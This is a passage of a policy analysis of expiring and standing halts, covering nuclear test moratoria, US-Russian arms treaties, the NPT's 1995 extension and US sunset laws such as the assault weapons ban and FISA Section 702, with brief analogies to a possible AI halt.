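Nobody can assemble such a series in a few days. On 22 November 1961, Herbert Scoville briefed senior American officials on the Soviet tests. He said the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had probably begun the heavy build-up at its northern test site in July. He added that Soviet design work had clearly continued vigorously since 1958. These were intelligence estimates, but they fit the speed of what followed. If they were right, the preparations were well under way while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating a ban in Geneva.

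American laboratories had also kept working, as Eisenhower had said they would. Glenn Seaborg, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy that the laboratories had used the data from the 1958 tests about as far as they could. Some new weapons differed from tested designs as much as was prudent without another test explosion. The United States was less prepared to carry out tests, which Seaborg blamed on the moratorium. Underground tests required shafts up to 2,000 feet deep. In one extreme case, workers dug for almost two months to recover a usable sample of radioactive debris.

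Atmospheric tests were quicker once a site was available. In late November, nearly three months after Kennedy's order, Seaborg's committee was still considering Pacific sites. Eniwetok was the best technically but presented political difficulties, and Christmas Island might not be available. The committee had reviewed 49 possible shots and recommended at least 27 of them, with a target date of 1 April.

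It is less clear how much the Soviet head start mattered. Seaborg thought the Soviets had caught up with the United States in parts of thermonuclear technology and perhaps overtaken it. But his committee was arguing for more tests, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was sceptical. He wrote "not impressive" beside its argument about battlefield weapons and "Of course it can be done" beside its account of the difficulties of large underground tests. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, said the real issue was whether the United States lacked anything it needed for its security.

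The prospect of a repeat worried Seaborg most. Even a treaty could not stop the Soviet Union from spending several years on preparations and then testing again. Bundy asked whether an extra clause could prevent this, but the officials could not think of one. Another official suggested that the United States prepare as well. Seaborg thought this impractical, and Bundy agreed that it would be hard for the United States to prepare for tests it had promised by treaty not to conduct.

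The American lead that had made a halt attractive to Washington was also in doubt. One official recalled that the American position had rested on being so far ahead that the country could safely stop testing. The way the first halt ended had also made a second one harder to obtain. Secretary of State Dean Rusk now said that Washington would not accept another "unpoliced moratorium" during negotiations.

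### Did the Soviet Union break a promise?

The American moratorium had expired, as Eisenhower announced, twenty months before the Soviet Union resumed testing. Rusk nevertheless spoke of "the Soviet breaking of the moratorium", and many Americans saw it that way. Only the Soviet pledge of 1959 remained, and it was not binding under any treaty and contained an exception. If the Soviet Union had pledged not to test until another country did, as TIME described it, France met that condition in February 1960. France's test would also count under a narrower reading that covered only Western tests, since France was a member of NATO.

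The French tests look more like an excuse for the Soviet return to testing than a cause of it. The Soviet Union did not test for eighteen months after the first French explosion, and by then Berlin was in crisis and the preparations were complete. The stronger complaint is that the Soviet Union prepared its test sites while negotiating in Geneva. But the contrast with American conduct is smaller than it first appears, since the Eisenhower administration had itself planned a quiet return to testing in 1960. The Soviet Union also announced its decision a day or two before its first explosion. The same notice from an American president would have satisfied Eisenhower's promise, because he had never specified a notice period.

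In August 1963, the three states signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground testing, which avoided the dispute over inspections, and underground tests then became routine.

### The law of 1992

The next American halt began as a law. In 1992, Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell secured an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment stopped all testing for nine months, allowed a limited number of tests after that, and banned all underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested.

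The American commitment to the 1958 halt would end if nobody acted, whereas under the 1992 law inaction mostly favoured the halt. Some testing could resume after the first nine months, but after the last date the default became a ban, and opponents would have needed a new law to prevent it. The amendment thus combined a short sunset halt with a later standing halt. Lawmakers who could not have agreed to an immediate permanent ban could accept one that was four years away.

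The limited tests never took place. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear test since September 1992. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion, but the Senate has never approved it.

The final stage of the law remains in the U.S. Code, under *Testing of nuclear weapons*. The American prohibition "is lifted" if a foreign state tests after 30 September 1996. No vote is needed, the size of the test does not matter, and the provision does not provide for reinstating the ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, so on a plain reading the statutory ban on underground testing ended in 1998.

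Few people seem to have noticed that the wording of the American testing ban lets North Korea's past tests lift it. In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that a defence bill then before the Senate would end the moratorium because it contained this wording. The newspaper was right about what the wording meant, but according to the U.S. Code it dates from the act of 2 October 1992.

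For more than a quarter of a century the United States has again been free to test, at least under this law, and has not done so. This resembles 1960, but the present halt is sturdier for several reasons, one of which is the CTBT. The treaty is not in force because several of the named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, argues that all 187 signatories have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The five permanent members of the Security Council said in 2016 that a test explosion would defeat it.

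The weapons laboratories also need explosive tests less than they once did. By 1961, they had learned nearly all they could from calculation. Since 1994, they have had a multibillion-dollar programme of computer modelling and other experiments, which lets the government certify each year that the stockpile works. A halt is easier to sustain when the people it restrains have a substitute for what they gave up. The United States also has the most to lose from a general return to testing. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports specialists' view that other countries would follow an American test and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

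### Testing "on an equal basis"

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests the weapons. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others missiles, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. Russia replied that it would test if any other country did, according to Reporter.gr's *Το... παρελθόν ΗΠΑ, Κίνας, Ρωσίας στις πυρηνικές δοκιμές*. Khrushchev's government had taken almost the same position in 1959.

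What counts as an "equal basis" depends on what other countries are doing. In February 2026, the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He made the accusation in the week that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. The organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence officials disagreed among themselves, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which cites a New York Times report. In March, DiNanno told senators that the form of an American testing programme was still undecided, but he did not rule out full underground explosions. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* notes that Russia and China deny the American charges.

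A halt that lasts until another country tests depends on being able to detect tests. The American theory is that China muffled its explosion by decoupling, which means setting it off in a way that weakens the seismic signal. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the first moratorium, warned in 1958 that the Soviets could do this. The CTBT would allow inspectors to visit a suspected site at short notice, but it is not yet in force, and the United States and China are among the states that must still ratify it. Until then, each government can judge for itself whether a rival's test has ended the halt.

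The United States has also returned to preparing for nuclear tests. In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, argued that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada desert, with the stated purpose of improving the detection of decoupled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). After the experiment, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

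Congress has shown little interest in settling the question. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reported that the Senate committee that drafts the annual defence bill took up no amendments on testing in 2026, although some Republican offices had considered language to improve readiness for very small explosive tests. A draft amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would reverse the default by requiring the president to give Congress 180 days' notice and barring any test until Congress passed a resolution approving it. If the reason was a foreign test, the resolution would need the votes of two thirds of the full Senate. Thirty-four senators could therefore keep the American ban in place after a foreign test, whereas the 1992 wording lifts the ban in that case without any vote in Congress.

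## Strategic arms treaties that reached their end date

Since 1972, Washington and Moscow have also agreed to limit their strategic nuclear forces, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each can strike the other's homeland. Every treaty that set such limits had an end date, and both governments had to consent to keep the limits in force beyond it. If either refused, the limits lapsed by default.

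Strategic arms treaties have reached their end date three times, in 1977, 2009 and 2026. No treaty capping strategic nuclear weapons was in force between October 1977 and December 1994, though the American and Soviet governments kept to the old limits for about half of that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* overlooks this gap when it calls 2026 the first time since 1972 without such a treaty. Governments can keep a treaty's limits by declaration after it ends, but it is much harder to keep the inspections that show whether anyone is respecting them.

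### SALT I and the limits that outlived it

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in May 1972. It limited the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines). It was to last five years from October 1972 unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. In September 1977 the two sides were still negotiating that agreement, SALT II.

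The United States and the Soviet Union did not extend SALT I, but issued separate statements instead. The United States declared that it intended to do nothing inconsistent with the expiring agreement, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and the Soviet Union made nearly the same promise. The separate statements avoided a vote in Congress, which a formal extension would probably have needed because a 1961 law barred the government from committing the country to arms limits without a treaty or legislation.

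The agreement was in force for five years, and the promises to keep observing it lasted more than eight years after that. Both navies retired older missile submarines as new ones arrived, to stay under the ceilings. The two governments treated SALT II much the same way after they signed it in 1979, although the United States never ratified it. In May 1986 President Reagan, who accused the Soviet Union of violations, announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits.

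SALT I's limits were easy to keep in place after the agreement expired. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, without inspectors, and could go on doing so. The limits also let both sides do what they most wanted, which was to put several warheads on each missile. The number of Soviet strategic warheads grew several-fold between 1972 and 1986. An AI halt that capped the number of data centres but not their computing power could survive for years in the same way and achieve little.

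### Fourteen months without START I

START I, which entered into force in December 1994, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and 1,600 missiles and bombers, and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. The treaty was to last fifteen years, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time. They preferred to negotiate a replacement, partly because Russia wanted less intrusive monitoring, but they had not finished when START I expired on 5 December 2009.

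The day before, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the treaty. Their statement contained no numbers and did not extend any inspections. Inspectors stopped visiting bases, and the two sides stopped exchanging the data the treaty required on their forces and the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights (telemetry). American monitors left their permanent post at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk.

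Satellite surveillance continued, as did advance notice of missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement required. Both arsenals were well below START I's ceilings by then, so neither government had to give anything up to stay within them. A second treaty, SORT, remained in force throughout the gap but did not restrain either side, because its ceiling of 2,200 warheads applied only from 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to end. New START replaced it before then.

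New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, fourteen months after START I expired, and inspections could not begin until April. Supporters in the US Senate cited the loss of inspections as a reason to approve the treaty quickly. The lapse put more pressure on the United States than on Russia because the United States valued inspections more.

New START did not restore all the monitoring that ended with START I. Americans were no longer stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side shared telemetry from at most five missile tests a year, whereas START I had required open sharing with few exceptions. The lapse may have strengthened Russia's bargaining position on these points, but both governments wanted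 a cheaper and simpler system. New START also no longer restricted new types of missile, which reduced the need for telemetry.

### New START's single extension

New START allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve of empty launchers ready to fill. Each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could go to an operational base, pick a missile and count its warheads, though the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

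Article XIV of New START gave the treaty ten years, until February 2021, and let the parties extend it by up to five more. After those five years, only a new agreement could keep the limits legally in force. Either party could also end the treaty by giving three months' notice of withdrawal if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

In 2020, the Trump administration tried to use the treaty's approaching end date as a bargaining tool. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia refused. President Biden took office in January 2021, about two weeks before the treaty was due to expire. On 3 February, with two days left, the two countries extended it for the full five years without those conditions.

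Threatening a harsh default worked well for Oregon's school boards, but it works only if the other side fears the default more than the proposer does. Russia apparently did not, or it expected a better offer from the next American president. The end date put pressure on Washington as well as Moscow, and a new president took over the negotiations just before the deadline.

### Inspections stopped first

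By the time New START expired, little of it remained in effect except its numerical limits. The United States and Russia had agreed to suspend on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Attempts to restart them failed in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and Russia formally notified Washington on 28 February. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and Britain. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reports that a month later a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing all information under the treaty, including notices of missile tests. The next day Russia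 clarified that it would still give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement, which had stayed in force during the gap after START I. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data.

| Part of New START | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | March 2020, by mutual agreement |
| Russian data, notifications and telemetry | 2023, after Russia's suspension |
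| American data, notifications and telemetry | 2023, in response |
| Legal duty to keep the limits | 5 February 2026 |
| The limits in practice | Russia says it will keep them while the United States does; Washington has made no pledge |

New START had no clause on suspension, and the United States never accepted Russia's suspension as valid. Suspending the treaty let Russia stop inspections while keeping the limits on both countries' forces, which withdrawal would have ended. Negotiators who argue over when a halt should expire may therefore miss the more likely danger that one party will stop cooperating with verification years earlier, while the halt is still formally in force.

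The loss of inspections mattered most for warheads. Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not the number of warheads inside a missile, which inspectors had counted. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It assessed that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this assessment rested on satellites and other intelligence. State Department reports since the suspension had found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits.

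What an AI data centre is computing can't be seen from above, much like a warhead, though the building itself is as visible as a missile silo. If inspections lapsed, governments could probably still count large data centres, but they would soon be arguing about what was running inside them.

### An offer without a reply

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for one year after it expired, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026 that Washington had never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired the next day. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

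The treaty could not be extended again and an informal arrangement needed both presidents' agreement, so Washington could let the legal limits lapse by doing nothing. Under a standing treaty, a president who wanted to be free of the limits would have had to give notice of withdrawal and state which extraordinary events justified it.

On the day of expiry, Axios reported that Russian and American negotiators in Abu Dhabi had also discussed a shorter arrangement, under which both countries would informally respect the limits for six months while they resumed arms control talks. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not, and neither president had approved the idea. Later in February, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" and that the matter was still up to the president, according to the Libertarian Institute's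 *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). The six months would have ended in August. By then, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

Russia made its own promise on 11 February, when the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that it would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Putin's offer would have expired after a year, but Lavrov's pledge has a condition in place of a deadline, as did the SALT statements of 1977 and the Soviet testing pledge of 1959. Lavrov added that he had reason to think the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits, but Washington has not said so.

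### Has either side gone above the limits?

Estimates of deployed warheads for 2026 are not directly comparable with New START's limit, because they count bomber weapons differently. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports estimates of about 1,770 deployed warheads on each side, more than 200 above the limit. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* explains that its own figures include the weapons stored at bomber bases.

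The difference explains the whole US excess. According to Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок*, about 1,370 of the roughly 1,770 US warheads were on long-range missiles, 300 were at bomber bases and 100 were shorter-range bombs in Europe, which New START did not cover. Counting the missile warheads and one per bomber gives a total below 1,500. The same correction also lowers the Russian total, but leaves it much nearer the limit. There seems to be no public evidence that either country has clearly exceeded the limits since the treaty expired. However, the estimates come from the first months of 2026, and a small Russian increase would be hard to detect.

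Both countries could go well beyond the limits if they chose to. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how quickly they could load warheads from storage:

| Force | Possible increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | up to 800 weapons | days or weeks for those already at bases |
| American submarines | 400 to 500 warheads, realistically | many months |
| American land-based missiles | up to 400 warheads | considerable, with some silos taking years |
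| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 warheads | subject to similar constraints |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 warheads | subject to similar constraints |

If the United States and Russia both expanded as much as possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Some preparations were planned around the treaty's end date. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START. The money was for work after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's last day.

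The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* argues that the United States needs about 2,400 deployed warheads to deter Russia and China. But Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began a build-up, Russia could load warheads faster. That advantage would give Washington a reason for restraint even without a treaty.

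Cost and habit also help explain why the limits have held so far. Both countries planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels, and the American programme is already late. Changing those plans would take money and time. Companies that had planned for a compute cap to expire, by contrast, would lose money if they kept to it afterwards.

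### The Shenzhen declaration

On 1 October 2026, Putin said that Russia was ready to return to talks on strategic arms but had received no answer to its proposals, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. Trump wanted any new agreement to include China. Each additional state whose consent is required can bring about the default by refusing. China had little reason to accept equal limits. Outlook India (2026) cites estimates of about 620 Chinese warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States, though China has been adding about 100 a year.

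The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration does not mention New START or any limit on arsenals. According to Vedomosti, Trump did not rule out mutual inspections under some future agreement. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

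The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, points out that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with France and Britain since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball campaigns for disarmament and harshly criticizes Trump, but he and Ryabkov broadly agree on the prospects for talks.

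At the end of 2026, the limits depended on a conditional Russian promise and on the fact that the United States had not yet decided to exceed them. The SALT statements of 1977 were stronger because both governments made them while negotiating a successor agreement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missing default

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all its members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five commit to negotiating towards disarmament. Because the treaty bans the other members from developing a dangerous technology, it has more in common with a global AI halt than the treaties between Washington and Moscow do.

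The 1967 American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made it permanent. Several states without nuclear weapons objected to giving them up forever in exchange for untested promises. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that had not given notice to leave. The compromise, Article X.2, called for a conference twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force to "decide whether the Treaty shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, not just of those voting.

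The treaty entered into force in March 1970, so the conference was due in 1995. By then the treaty had 178 parties, and a decision required 90 votes. Article X.2 set no default outcome if the conference split between the three options and none reached 90, and lawyers disagreed about what would follow.

On one reading, the treaty would have lapsed, because "extending" it implies that it has a term, which ends unless somebody prolongs it. On the other, the treaty would have stayed in force until the conference chose one of the options listed in the article. The article set a date for the conference but none for the treaty to end, and ending the treaty was not among the options. The second reading fits the text better, but no court had ruled on the question, and a government looking for a way out could have relied on the first. States would have had to decide for themselves whether they were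 still bound, at a time when they were least able to agree.

The options also had different defaults. A single fixed extension would have ended the treaty when the period ran out, because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference. A series of periods needed a rule for moving from one to the next. Indonesia and ten other states proposed 25-year periods, each beginning automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. Under this proposal, as under indefinite extension, the treaty would have continued in a deadlock. But it added a regular date on which the nuclear powers would have to answer for their record on disarmament, with at least some risk of losing the treaty.

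Canada proposed extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and gathered more than 100 sponsors, above the 90 needed for a majority. Supporters could have won a vote, but they did not want a permanent treaty that a large minority had openly opposed. Delegations also had not settled whether the ballot would be secret, which mattered to governments under pressure from Washington. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, put together a package that most of the doubters could tolerate, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May 1995. The extension decision states that a majority for it "exists", so governments that disliked the outcome could let it pass without endorsing it.

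The doubters received two further decisions and a resolution in exchange. One decision strengthened the treaty's reviews, to be held every five years with preparatory meetings in between. The other set out principles and objectives for disarmament, including completion of the CTBT by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons. The resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states had demanded because Israel had not joined the NPT.

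The nuclear powers delivered only part of this. Negotiators finished the CTBT by the deadline, but it is still not in force. Talks on weapons material have never properly started, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Critics of the 1995 deal argue that the non-nuclear states permanently gave up their leverage in return for promises that the nuclear powers had little reason to keep once the extension was agreed.

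That leverage was weaker than it looked, though, because most non-nuclear states relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building nuclear weapons. They could threaten to let it lapse, but few would have wanted to do so. Each state also kept the right to withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea used that right in 2003, and the treaty remained in force.

A single extension of 25 years would have run out in 2020. The parties were due to hold a review conference that spring, but the pandemic delayed it until August 2022, when Russia blocked agreement on a final document. Because the treaty no longer had an end date, neither the delay nor the deadlock affected its legal force.

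## Expiry dates in American law: bans that lapsed and powers that were renewed

Congress can revive an expired law only by passing it again. That takes a majority in each house and the president's signature, and most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A restriction with an end date can therefore lapse even when a majority in one or both houses wants to keep it.

### The assault weapons ban

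In May 1994 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 214 to ban the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. The Senate had approved a similar ban by 56 to 43 the previous November, and President Clinton signed the final version that September as part of a large crime bill. To win over reluctant members, supporters had agreed that the ban would end after ten years and that owners could keep what they already had. One switched vote in the House would have produced a tie and defeated the ban, so it might not have passed without the expiry date.

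The exemption for existing weapons made the ban hard to evaluate. Manufacturers increased production before it took effect, and millions of large magazines stayed in circulation. Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004 and concluded that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure, partly because the old stock was shrinking so slowly. The ban expired after ten years, before anyone could see its effect without that stock. A halt on AI training that left existing models in use would be similarly hard to evaluate by its first expiry date.

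In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign a renewal but did not press for one, and the Republican leaders of the House never scheduled a vote. The ban ended on 13 September 2004. Its opponents, who had needed to win a House vote to block it in 1994, could now end it by preventing a vote.

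Gun makers could sell the banned models again the next day, and AR-15-style rifles became some of the most popular in the country. The House passed a new ban in 2022 by 217 to 213, almost the same margin as in 1994, but the Senate did not vote on it. If the original ban had been permanent, either the Senate majority of 2004 or the House majority of 2022 could have blocked its repeal.

### Twenty-six years of offshore drilling bans

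From the early 1980s, Congress banned new oil and gas leases in certain coastal waters by forbidding the Interior Department to spend money on them. This was a clause in the department's annual spending bill, so the votes on that bill don't show how many members supported the ban. The first clause covered waters off central and northern California. Later versions covered nearly all of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and part of the Gulf of Mexico.

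Although the ban expired every year, it lasted for 26 years and in practice worked much like a standing halt. Each year's spending bill started largely from the previous year's text, so opponents had to get the clause removed from a bill that Congress needed to pass anyway.

This changed when the price of petrol passed four dollars a gallon in the summer of 2008. Republicans campaigned for more drilling, and in July President Bush lifted a separate presidential ban that would otherwise have run until 2012. The congressional ban was due to expire on 30 September. Democratic leaders in the House left it out of the stopgap spending bill rather than fight Bush over it just before a possible government shutdown and an election. The need to pass spending bills had protected the ban for decades, but this time it helped the ban's opponents.

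Drilling did not follow. A company needs a lease before it can drill, and the government takes years to plan a lease sale. The Obama administration proposed opening part of the Atlantic in March 2010, then dropped the idea after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that spring. By 2025 the government had still not held a new lease sale off the Atlantic or Pacific coast. Oil companies thus still needed further permission after the ban had gone. Gun makers faced no such barrier in 2004, and AI companies would face none after a halt unless the law required a licence for each large training run.

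### One objection in the Senate

The security programme for chemical plants had far more support than either ban. Congress created it in 2006, also through a spending act. Plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals had to write security plans, accept inspections and have staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it by two years.

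Days before the deadline, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. In his floor speech, Paul (2023) said of the programme, "I am actually for it." But according to ICIS's *Senator’s opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023), he wanted an amendment that would score every future bill on how far it duplicated existing programmes. He also complained of the burden on business and of overlap with other regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) notes that government auditors had found some duplication with six other federal programmes and some gaps in coverage.

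Paul could not have defeated the bill in an ordinary vote. But an ordinary vote takes floor time, and the Senate spent its last day before the summer recess on an $886 billion defence bill. The programme expired as the recess began. The expiry date allowed Paul to demand something in return for renewing a programme he said he supported, whereas his objection would have had no effect on a permanent one.

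The agency that ran the programme, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), stopped enforcing it. Four months later Murray (2023), who led CISA's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that before the lapse CISA had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, finding security gaps at more than a third of them, and checking about 9,000 names a month against the watchlist. She added that the agency would probably have identified a suspected terrorist during the lapse. Her figures don't support this well. The checks had begun in late 2015 and had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties, or roughly one every nine months. Unless such discoveries had become more common, another four months of checks would quite likely have found no one.

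The programme has not returned. *Chemical Security* (September 2026), by Congress's auditing office, GAO, reported that plants still had no access to the watchlist, which private companies can't search themselves. GAO recommended a voluntary checking service, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. For a time, the government kept paying most of the staff after they had lost the power to enforce anything. Now that many have left, reviving the programme would require new staff as well as a vote.

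### The Patriot Act

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire on 31 December 2005, partly to reassure members who thought Congress was moving too fast. In 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent.

The other two allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another and court orders for business records. Congress kept renewing them, together with a 2004 power to monitor suspects who had no known link to a foreign group. The renewals show that an expiry date achieves little when legislators lack the facts. Under a secret court interpretation, the government was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. Many members who voted to renew it in 2011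 did not know this, and the public learned of it only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency.

When the next expiry date came, in June 2015, critics had the information and could use the deadline. The three powers lapsed for almost two days. Congress then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection of phone records.

They lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had just passed a renewal by 278 to 136, and in May the Senate passed its own version, with added safeguards, by 80 to 16. President Trump, who believed the FBI had spied on his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto. House Republicans withdrew their support, some Democrats wanted stronger safeguards, and the House leadership cancelled its vote. Each house had approved a renewal by about two thirds or more, but the two never agreed on a text. The powers have not returned,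 although the FBI may still use them in investigations that began before they expired.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an automatic repeal date. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The main dispute is about Americans who communicate with a target, because the FBI can search the collected messages for their names without a warrant. In 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment to require a warrant. The tie defeated the amendment, and Congress renewed the law until April 2026 without that requirement.

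The two sides still disagree about what that renewal did. In a fact sheet, Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than fifty reforms. Goitein (2026), who works on surveillance at the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told Congress that the renewal also greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

In April 2026 the law reached its end date again.

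| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Renew for five years, or for 18 months | Both fail in the House; Congress extends the law from 20 to 30 April |
| 29 April | Renew until April 2029 | Passes the House, 235 to 191; the Senate does not take it up |
| 30 April | Extend to 12 June | Passes the House, 261 to 111, and the Senate |
| 5 June | Take up the House's renewal | Fails in the Senate, 47 to 52 |
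| 11 June | Extend to 2 July | Fails in the House, 198 to 218 |

Short extensions pass more easily than long ones because supporters keep the power for now and reformers soon get another deadline to use. But every extension still has to pass. The April deals moved the next deadline to June. According to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), Congress had seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. Then, shortly before the deadline, Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (Axios, 2026) reported that Democrats refused to extend the law unless Trump reversed his choice.

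The last proposed extension needed a two-thirds vote under a fast-track procedure but failed to win even a simple majority. The Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) reported that 19 Republicans joined nearly every Democrat in voting against it. An 18-month renewal in April would have kept the law out of the quarrel over Pulte. Frequent deadlines make it more likely that one will fall during an unrelated dispute, and an AI halt with a short term would run the same risk.

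### Why collection continued after the law expired

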